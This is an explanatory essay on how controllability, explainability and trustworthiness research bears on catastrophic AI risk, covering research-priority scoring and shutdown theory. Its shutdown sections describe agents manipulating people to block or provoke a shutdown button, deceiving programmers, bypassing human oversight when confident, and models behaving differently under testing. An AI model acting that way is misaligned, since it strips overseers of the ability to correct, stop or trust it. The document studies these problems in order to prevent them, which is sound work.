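# How research on controllable, explainable and trustworthy AI bears on catastrophic risk

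## The three research areas and the catastrophes in question

Controllable, explainable and trustworthy AI are three overlapping areas of research. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct, limit and stop an AI system. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced an output or took an action. Trustworthiness is a set of properties, usually reliability, robustness, security, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, that should together justify relying on a system. Much of the work in these areas began with harms far smaller than a catastrophe, such as a car's vision system misreading a road sign or a bank refusing a loan for reasons nobody can explain.

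Making AI systems controllable, explainable and trustworthy would presumably help prevent catastrophes caused by a system that acts against the wishes of everyone around it. It is much less clear that it would help prevent catastrophes caused by a system that does exactly what a terrorist or a dictator tells it to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, concludes that the science of building trustworthy AI still does not adequately address some severe risks.

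### Language models, agents and training

Most of the systems in question run on language models. Burden (2023) explains in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that a language model is essentially a program that predicts the next word of a text from what it has seen before. Models that learn to do this on a very large body of text can also do many other things, including arithmetic, summarising and answering questions, often with only a description of the task in the input.

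The program is a neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of different strengths, called "weights". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In training, the network produces outputs for a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to improve performance. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or answers that a computer can check. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as a set of rules, so a developer cannot read the finished model the way a programmer reads ordinary software.

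When a trained network processes a text, each layer computes numbers and passes them on to the next. These numbers are the model's activations, and much of the research on explaining language models tries to work out what they represent. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Anyone can read it, which makes it far more convenient than activations. But a chain of thought is not automatically honest or readable, and Casper and Mindermann list keeping it so among the field's research priorities.

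An AI agent is a system, typically a language model with extra software around it, that makes plans, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on the web or hand tasks to other agents. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice has no effect until a person follows it, an agent poses the risk that it may take a harmful action before anyone checks it.

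Training can also produce a competent model that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or shows dispositions its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In the first, developers reward a flawed stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In the second, the model draws the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the old location, because it had not learned that the coin was the goal.

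### Controllability

In engineering, "control" means managing a system's behaviour towards a desired outcome despite disturbances and uncertainty. A thermostat does this by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, applies this vocabulary to AI. A controller must be able to observe the system's state and move it to another state. Control must pass between the system and the controller at a definite point, ideally quickly and with little interruption, and each transfer uses resources and involves some uncertainty on both sides. The controller may be a human or "another external agent", and the specification does not specify who it should be. That is reasonable in an engineering standard, but for some catastrophes the controller's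 identity is the main thing one would want to know.

A second line of work starts from the worry that the system itself might resist human control. Burden traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that the first machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity would be the last invention they need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Steve Omohundro later pointed out that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since it cannot achieve the goal if it no longer exists. Soares and colleagues then showed how hard it is to design a system that has no incentive either to stop people from pressing its off switch or to make them press it. They were seeking corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

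Day-to-day control depends on the role people play in the process. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With a human in the loop, for example, a physician reviews a suggested diagnosis and decides on the treatment. With a human on the loop, an operator might watch an autonomous vehicle remotely and step in only in an emergency. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. Frontier developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, including in safety evaluations, which complicates this scheme. Casper and Mindermann warn that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system.

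### Explainability

Early research on explainable AI dealt mostly with classifiers and other predictive models, which sort cases into categories or score them. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Trustworthy AI*. One is to use a model that people can follow by design, such as a small decision tree. The other is to explain a complicated model after the fact. Researchers turned to the second approach because deep neural networks performed better than the models people could follow. They commonly fit a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one, either everywhere or near a single decision, and take the explanation from the simple model. Because the simple model is only an approximation, the explanation may be inaccurate. Researchers can measure how closely the two models match, but there is no agreed measure of explainability. Many evaluations ask people how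 satisfied they are or how much they trust the system, and a wrong explanation could still score well on these questions.

Interpretability is the part of explainability research that studies a model's internal computations, and with large language models it has become a field of its own. Different people also want different kinds of explanation. Li and colleagues note that a rejected loan applicant wants to know why, and what would change the result, while a bank executive wants to find defects in the credit system. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on public-sector AI, connects the applicant's kind of explanation to contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. In that paper's reading of the European Union's expert guidelines, explaining a decision means describing the technical and human processes behind it, which one could do quite well without examining the model's internal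 computations.

A developer who suspects that a model has a hidden goal needs evidence of what the model is computing. The model's stated reasons are weak evidence, because a model with a hidden goal might give the same reasons as one without. So a system could satisfy every applicant who asks for an explanation of a decision and still be opaque to its developers in the respect that matters most for catastrophic risk. Conversely, a finding about activations may be very useful to an engineer but mean nothing to a rejected applicant.

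Explanation and control support each other. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that people can control a system effectively only if they understand it, so designers should build explainability in from the start and prefer the more explainable model whenever it meets the performance requirements. The performance condition matters a lot because the most capable models are also among the hardest to explain. Control also depends less on understanding than the paper suggests. People can cut the power to a machine they do not understand at all, although they have no good way of telling when they should.

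### Trustworthiness

The term "trustworthy AI" descends from "trustworthy computing". *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) begins its history with *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies, and a January 2002 memo in which Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff how important trustworthy products were. Over two decades, "trustworthy computing" came to cover reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI systems, Wing adds accuracy on new data, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, ethical conduct and "others, yet to be identified". Robustness means keeping the intended behaviour under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. A classifier that lacked it failed to recognise a stop sign with graffiti on it.

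Governments and academics have since produced many such lists. Kowald and colleagues condense them into six requirements: human agency and oversight; fairness and non-discrimination; transparency and explainability; robustness and accuracy; privacy and security; and accountability. The first is largely controllability and the third is explainability, so this scheme makes both research areas parts of trustworthiness. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the three areas an oversight tool belongs to. Laws add their own definitions for their own purposes.

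The properties on the lists can also conflict. Li and colleagues say that protecting privacy may limit how fully an output can be explained, and they cite findings that training a model to withstand attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary test cases. When a system improves on one property and gets worse on another, whether it has become more trustworthy depends on how much weight each property is given.

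Wing also sets out what it would take to prove that a system deserves trust. Ordinary software verification shows that a program *M* satisfies a property *P* for every possible input, written *M* ⊨ *P*. For a model that learned from data, Wing proposes *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that the model has the property given assumptions *D* about the data, including data that nobody has seen yet. This raises the question of how anyone can trust *D*. It also restricts proof to properties that people can formalise, and Wing doubts that transparency or ethics will be among them. Both limits seem serious for catastrophes, because a property such as "does not help anyone to seize a country" is hard to state as a formula, and a catastrophe may well begin under conditions that *D* left out.

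### Catastrophes and how they might happen

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Some statutes set numerical thresholds for such harm. Existential risk is the extreme case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

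A failure mode is a way that a system, or the society using it, can go wrong. There is no standard list. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while Hendrycks and colleagues sort them by cause: intent, competition, accident, and the AI itself. Five failure modes cover most of these risks.

Misuse is people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people by releasing a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they fear that AI assistants could multiply that number. The concern has become more concrete since 2023. Casper and Mindermann report that by July 2026 several developers could no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse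 risk from their models.

Unreliable AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car failed to detect a pedestrian and killed her. An accident of this type would become a catastrophe only if the system were connected to something much larger than a car. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gives the example of a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene, much as trading programs rapidly drove down share prices in the flash crash of 2010.

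Misaligned systems could also escape control. Bengio and colleagues say this requires a system that is capable of undermining control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. Five months later Casper and Mindermann called control-undermining capabilities and behaviours a major practical challenge to safety testing. The February judgement is therefore dated, though this does not show that loss of control is near.

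People could use AI to seize power. Surveillance and autonomous weapons might let a government or a company dominate everyone else. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) adds that technology could then perpetuate the values of one powerful group, which it calls value lock-in. This risk deserves separate treatment, even though it could be classed as misuse, because the culprits may be the system's lawful owners or operators, and most safeguards are built on the assumption that these people can be trusted.

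Finally, people could lose influence gradually. Bengio and colleagues describe passive loss of control, in which societies come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions until humans have little meaningful control. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term enfeeblement for a similar process, where people delegate more and more functions to machines and forget how to perform them. This can happen without any system malfunctioning, and each step may look sensible at the time, particularly to people whose competitors have already taken it.

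### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a decomposition from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is the source of danger, including its severity and prevalence. Exposure is the extent to which people or property come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Driving more slowly reduces the hazard of a car crash, choosing less dangerous roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The multiplication sign in the equation indicates only that the terms interact, so the equation should not be expected to turn three numbers into a probability of catastrophe.

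An extended version of the formula divides the result by the ability to cope. If people could do nothing to recover, the divisor would be zero and the risk infinite, which is how Hendrycks and Mazeika express the special status of existential risks. This makes the point vividly, but it gives every existential risk the same infinite size, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Their measure of reliability is more useful for comparisons. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines", so 90 per cent reliability is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Each additional nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. If existential failures occurred at random at a constant rate, an additional nine would also make the average wait for the first failure ten times longer. However, *p* is hard to measure. Engineers can estimate it for a component by testing many copies,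 but a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would make that estimate unreliable.

Hendrycks and Mazeika assign kinds of safety research to the terms of the equation. Alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability, while work on the surrounding institutions can affect all three. Estimating how much each kind reduces risk is a separate step. Within controllability, making a system corrigible reduces the hazard, while restricting its permissions or stopping it early reduces exposure. Explainability mainly reduces exposure, by helping developers find a hidden function before the public encounters it, though only if somebody acts on the finding. The rest of trustworthiness, especially robustness and security, mainly reduces vulnerability. Vulnerability has a slightly different meaning here, because robustness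 protects the model from attack and protects people only through the model.

The equation applies to one hazard at a time, which matters because the same research can lower the risk from one hazard and raise it from another. For example, an agent that follows its operator's instructions exactly poses less risk of escaping control, but it is more useful to an operator who is planning a coup.

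## Two attempts to score research by its effect on existential risk

The risk equation can show which part of a risk a piece of research might reduce, but not by how much. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, tried to estimate the amount by scoring ten research areas out of ten. Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve research problems and designed a questionnaire for assessing individual papers. Critch calls his scores "entirely subjective", and Hendrycks and Mazeika call theirs rough estimates. The reasons given for the scores are more useful than the scores themselves, and in a few places they can be partly checked against later events.

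### One person and one system, or many of each

Critch's table grew out of a longer report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which Critch and Krueger (2020) treat the use of AI as delegation and sort cases by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. In single/single delegation, one person hands a task to one AI system. An organisation also counts as one person if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one. In multi/multi delegation, many people or organisations rely on many systems, which also interact with each other. The mixed cases are single/multi, with one person and many systems, and multi/single, with many people and one system.

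Delegation requires the human abilities of comprehension, instruction and control. Comprehension corresponds roughly to explainability. Instruction means telling the system what to do. Control covers only the emergency part of controllability, such as shutting a system down when comprehension and instruction have failed.

Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with the single/single case, but Critch and Krueger think that case will not last. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators can make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to reproduce it. They call this the multiplicity thesis. The report gives historical evidence on both sides of whether people could then coordinate without new technical tools. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after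 scientists discovered the problem, but in the First World War, military tactics lagged far behind the machine gun. Critch and Krueger do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they argue that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems before society urgently needs the solutions.

The report covers 29 research directions and discusses possible harmful side effects of each. Excluding directions with such effects would have left the list almost empty. The report explicitly leaves them unranked. Five months later, Critch published a ranking of established research areas, not the 29 directions.

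### The scores and the reasons for them

In the table, "helpfulness" measures how much further contributions to an area would help prevent AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. It accounts for everything people are likely to do with the results, including harmful things. "Neglect" measures how far technical progress in an area falls short of what Critch thinks is necessary, so a popular area can still be neglected.

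| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | one person, one system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | many people, many systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | many people, one system | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | one person, one system | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | no people, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 |
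| Preference learning | one person, one system | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Robustness research and preference learning scored lowest because companies have commercial reasons to pursue both. Companies need products that keep working when conditions differ from those in training, so they will pay for robustness research anyway, and Critch expects progress mainly to make them release products sooner. Critch expects preference learning, which builds models of what people want, to mostly help companies design products people use and advertisements they click on. Critch extends this argument to alignment research in general, meaning research on getting a system to do what a person or institution wants, because faster progress there would put powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to negotiate treaties.

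Human-robot interaction scores well mainly for its effect on researchers, who have to think about real people and their vulnerabilities. Critch concedes that some of this research aims at deceiving people. Fairness research makes engineers encode values that serve a whole society, and it might create resistance to concentrated power, since it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without asking people. The case for accountability rests on a comparison with drug companies, which need certification, standard safety procedures and outside audits before they may develop viruses. In 2020 a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private. Critch hopes that researchers who are uneasy about opaque products will become uneasy about opaque companies too, but there is little evidence for this, and much more than a technical paper is needed to get an industry regulated.

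Interpretability should stop developers from misjudging their own systems and make it easier to hold them accountable. But Critch thinks the most important benefit may be diplomatic. Institutions that depend heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, and if they could inspect each other's systems, they might find it easier to cooperate and sign treaties.

Three areas in the table concern one person and one system, yet they score 1, 6 and 8. The ranking therefore depends less on whether a problem is single/single or multi/multi than on who will use the results and whether someone would have paid for them anyway.

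### Research that makes demands feasible

In Critch's main account, technical research reduces existential risk by influencing politics. A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction". Legislators rarely pass rules that look technically impossible. A company can easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the method for meeting it is ten years of research away, but less easily if the method is one year away or already published. Critch therefore recommends that researchers anticipate demands that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete they are.

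Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, replied in the comments that the most important demands may need no new research. Medical device makers must document every step of development, and a regulator can audit the records and block a product. Governments could impose the same duties on AI companies without new interpretability, fairness or accountability research. Daniel Filan objected that many demands are unjust or ineffective, for example when an established company captures its regulator and uses the rules against new competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands.

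Holtman's point seems right for demands about procedure, but it has less force against demands about the system itself. For example, documentation cannot prove to a regulator that a model has no hidden goal if nobody knows how to look for hidden goals.

### Christiano's and Shah's objections

Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, two alignment researchers, both had papers on Critch's list of valuable work in preference learning, so the score of 1 applied to their own field. Christiano first questioned the claim about release dates. It makes sense if a company releases a product as soon as its reliability reaches some fixed level *X*. Better research then gets the product to *X* sooner without making the released version more reliable. But if the company releases the product when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a threshold *Y*, research that improves reliability would lead to more reliable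 products. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that one can treat it as the only factor.

Neither offered data, and the answer probably differs between industries. A pacemaker manufacturer has something like a fixed level. A chatbot company can release a model that sometimes invents facts if the model is fast and cheap enough, which is closer to Christiano's picture.

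Christiano also defended alignment research, arguing that AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants and that developers can make this less likely if they can better control what their systems are trying to do. Critch had described only two ways for alignment to reduce existential risk. It could serve as a metaphor for the larger problem of aligning AI's global effects with human existence, or it could produce powerful systems for making the world safer, which Critch compared to taking over the world. Christiano pointed out that aligned systems could also help without anything like a takeover, by helping people negotiate and draft agreements.

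They also disagreed about what would happen after researchers solved the single/single problem. Christiano expected firms and governments to use aligned systems through existing institutions, and asked what technical research on many-party problems would add. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power does not make a society healthier and may hasten its destruction. He argued that systems need to fit into society, which requires them to be transparent and visibly fair. He thought existential failures at this societal level were more likely than failures in which a single system is misaligned with its users or creators.

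Shah argued that preference learning matters even if Critch is right about the risks. Most governance demands will have the form "make your AI systems satisfy property *P*", where *P* is a vague word such as "fair". Engineers must work out which behaviours satisfy *P*, train the system to produce them, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The training step uses preference learning methods, and the last step is a robustness problem. On this account, a company needs the two areas at the bottom of Critch's table to meet the demands that Critch wants it to meet. Critch answered Christiano but not Shah. Shah's objection doesn't depend on whether AI will resist people, and it is probably the best one in the thread.

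In a newsletter summary posted in the same thread, Shah attributed the remaining disagreement to the relative size of the risks. Shah put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10 per cent if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future, and was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the other risks.

### A million safe operations

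Critch also calculated how safe each use of AI would have to be if there were very many of them. The uses in question include a person handing a task to an AI system, a company deploying a system in a new setting, and an AI system upgrading another one. Suppose that such operations happen a million times and that any of them could cause a catastrophe. If each is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of them are safe with probability *p*^1,000,000. To be just 55 per cent sure that nothing goes wrong, we need

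*p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

or about 99.99994 per cent. The chance of failure per operation is then about 6 × 10⁻⁷. In the "nines" that Hendrycks and Mazeika use to measure reliability, this is −log₁₀(6 × 10⁻⁷), or roughly 6.2 nines.

A few extra nines of reliability per operation greatly raise the chance of getting through a million operations without a failure. That chance is practically zero with four nines, 37 per cent with six, 90 per cent with seven and 99 per cent with eight.

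The independence assumption is doubtful, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case where all million operations succeed or fail together, 55 per cent reliability for each would be enough. Correlation therefore lowers the reliability each operation needs, but it also means a single undiscovered flaw could affect every copy at once.

Testing to this standard would be very hard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 6 × 10⁻⁷, a developer would need about five million trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use. Critch asks how a thousand successes in a controlled setting could show that an operation is safe to perform a million times if the setting keeps changing. Critch acknowledges that this is a question for robustness research, which has a helpfulness score of 1. Christiano also noticed the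 tension between the need for robustness research and its low score. Critch thinks researchers worried about existential risk can learn a lot from robustness research, even though contributing to it does little good directly.

### Risk sheets and the balance with capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety deals with the environment around AI systems, for instance by using machine learning to defend computer networks or to improve political leaders' forecasts.

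Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to demand that every paper show a direct link to preventing a catastrophe. Older methods of accident analysis trace a chain of events back to a root cause, but complex systems have feedback loops and many contributing causes. A cheaper safety feature may help because more developers will include it, and a better alarm may help because operators will not learn to ignore it. Early work can matter for similar reasons. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They add that decision-makers in a crisis use whatever ideas are already available, which is close to Critch's argument about governance demands.

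An argument this broad could justify almost any research, so Hendrycks and Mazeika add that research should improve safety relative to general capability. Training a model on human feedback may make it behave better, but it may also make the model more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness has the same problem, since one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika call these gains in capability "capabilities externalities" and ask researchers to measure them. For example, someone who improves a detector of unusual inputs should also report the model's accuracy on ordinary images, because more accurate models tend to be better detectors anyway.

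The risk sheet turns all this into 15 questions, some with written answers and some with boxes to tick. Researchers describe a future scenario in which their work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, state whether the method depends on human reliability, and name a way it might hasten existential risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, including some of their own. On the sheet for a paper about training anomaly detectors, they note that such detectors could help entrench totalitarian regimes. They judge that the benefits outweigh this risk, but the sheet has no procedure for weighing them.

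Their sheet for adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, shows that a method can do well on the balance test and still have little effect on risk because few developers adopt it. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and raises training costs, so it clearly improves safety relative to capability. Those same drawbacks are why most real image classifiers do not use it.

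### Comparing the two sets of scores

Hendrycks and Mazeika give each of twelve problems one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Nine of the twelve get three dots for importance, so the importance scores barely distinguish the problems. Transparency, their term for understanding a model's inner workings, gets three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability. Two years earlier, Critch had considered interpretability fairly neglected and recommended it as a career.

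The two analyses disagree most about robustness. Critch's reading list for that area includes a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel on detecting inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika would class this as anomaly detection, which they give three dots for importance. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hendrycks and Mazeika define "importance" as the risk reduced if research makes substantial progress, while Critch's "helpfulness" also depends on what companies do with that progress. The analyses largely agree on preference learning, and both find that it makes products better whether or not it makes them safer.

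Neither set of scores has a unit or a margin of error, so an 8 does not mean eight times as much risk reduction as a 1. No one can check the scores against a record of existential catastrophes either. A single number can also hide a wide range of effects. Critch gives agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, a 3 because some applications could be extremely helpful and others dangerous, but a 3 could also describe a field that is only slightly useful. Allocating a research budget by these scores would be unwise. They are more useful for locating disagreements, such as the one about how companies decide when to release a product.

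### Where the effort went

Critch's forecasts of neglect are easier to check than the helpfulness scores, though the evidence is indirect. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the number of people working on technical AI safety has grown by about 21 per cent a year, and interpretability is among the three largest categories. This fits the forecast that neglect of interpretability would fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, but doesn't confirm it, because Critch measures progress relative to need, and a field with many researchers may still fall far short of what is needed.

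The aims of the work have also shifted. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers use fairly simple tools to find hidden goals or monitor models, without trying to reverse-engineer them completely. This is closer to Hendrycks and Mazeika's interest in using transparency to detect deception than to Critch's hope for treaties between institutions. Testing has also become a substantial activity. The review lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. None of Critch's ten areas was devoted to such tests.

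The forecast that accountability would remain fairly neglected, with a score of 5, is harder to assess. The review leaves out policy, standards, legislation and misuse, and its compilers say they mostly capture work that is easy to write up as a paper. Its counts therefore cannot show whether research on accountability has kept up.

Critch's table did not include corrigibility, as Holtman pointed out in 2020, although ARCHES did include a research direction on shutdown. In the 2025 review, 24 research agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 address the difficulty of making a system accept correction. Agendas vary greatly in size, so the ratio is only a rough guide to effort.

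## Shutdown: the theory and the tests

Corrigibility concerns the most basic form of control over an AI system, the ability to stop it. Ordinary software is easy to stop, but a system is harder to stop if it pursues a goal, can foresee that shutdown would keep it from achieving that goal, and has some means of interfering.

### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) treats an AI system as an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score on some utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every outcome. Omohundro's point about self-preservation then holds for almost any such formula, because even an agent with no survival instinct can score more by continuing to run. Similarly, if programmers specify the wrong goal by mistake, the agent would expect to score lower on that goal if they replaced it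 with the right one. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, even if it understands exactly what the programmers meant.

Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates new systems. Obeying a stop command meets only part of the first requirement.

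Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an agent for deception and for blocking its off switch is the wrong kind of solution. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

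Even a single shutdown button is hard to get right. Besides having no stake in whether anyone presses it, the agent should shut down when someone does, build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and otherwise do its normal work. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 points and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can manipulate them so that the probability falls to 0.1 or rises to 0.9, and doing so costs it one point of work if nobody presses the button. Its expected score then depends on how many points it gets for shutting down after a press:

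| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutdown earns too few points, the agent does best by keeping people away from the button. If it earns too many, the agent does best by getting people to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. With these numbers, the agent gains nothing from manipulating people only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points, and the range narrows as manipulation takes less effort. If manipulation took no effort, shutdown would have to be worth exactly as much as normal work. Setting the two equal is an improvement because it makes the agent indifferent to the button, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to spend even a little effort repairing a broken one.

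Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, later proved three theorems that suggest a similar difficulty. They show that agents that meet a few seemingly harmless conditions will often block or provoke a press of the shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) makes the more radical proposal of building agents that aim to be shut down. The obvious danger is the one in the bottom row of the table, but the proposal's defenders argue that designers can overcome it.

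### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure how much its planned action is worth to that human. The robot can act at once and bypass oversight, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

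Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

so switching off, at 0, is better than acting. But a human who knows the action's true value will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Waiting for such a human is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because it can learn from the human's decision whether to use it. If the human decided at random, the decision would carry no information and the robot would gain nothing by waiting for it.

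Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

With an error rate of 10 per cent this is 4.6, so waiting is still clearly best. Above about 43 per cent it is negative, and the robot should switch itself off. The outcome is less comfortable when the robot is more confident that its action is good:

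| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

From the second row down, the robot's alternative to waiting is to bypass the human. A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and it loses by deferring to anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. Sometimes we would want the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, so a robot that is certain has the same incentive to bypass the human even when it is wrong.

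Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and that the loss gets steeper as the robot has more actions to choose from. Companies that sell such systems would presumably feel some pressure to err on the side of confidence.

The game also covers only one decision, and the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal. If the robot had other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself. Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work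 better, but would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the designers have correctly specified what the agent is uncertain about, and doing so is much of the original problem.

### Arguments that full control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control sufficiently advanced AI, however they design it. Yampolskiy's later book, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?*, adds that an advanced system may be unable to explain its decisions, or may explain them using concepts that people are not intelligent enough to grasp. People who got used to accepting its answers anyway could not tell when the answers became wrong or manipulative. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) concludes that people can make some predictions about the systems they design, but not enough to make AI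 100 per cent safe.

The word "fully" matters here. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a tic-tac-toe program can be completely controllable, explainable and safe.

One of the arguments is a paradox. Suppose a system must follow every order literally, and someone orders it to "Disobey!" Whatever it does, it fails to follow an order. This shows that no system can carry out every conceivable order, but operators do not need one that can. A system that treated "Disobey!" as meaningless and reliably obeyed "Stop!" would be controllable enough for shutdown.

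The argument from undecidability is more serious. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can determine for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could correctly report whether any program was safe. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then behaves unsafely if the checker reports "safe" and safely if it reports "unsafe". The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Yampolskiy takes safety to be a property of this kind, and infers that we cannot simply test candidate AI systems for it.

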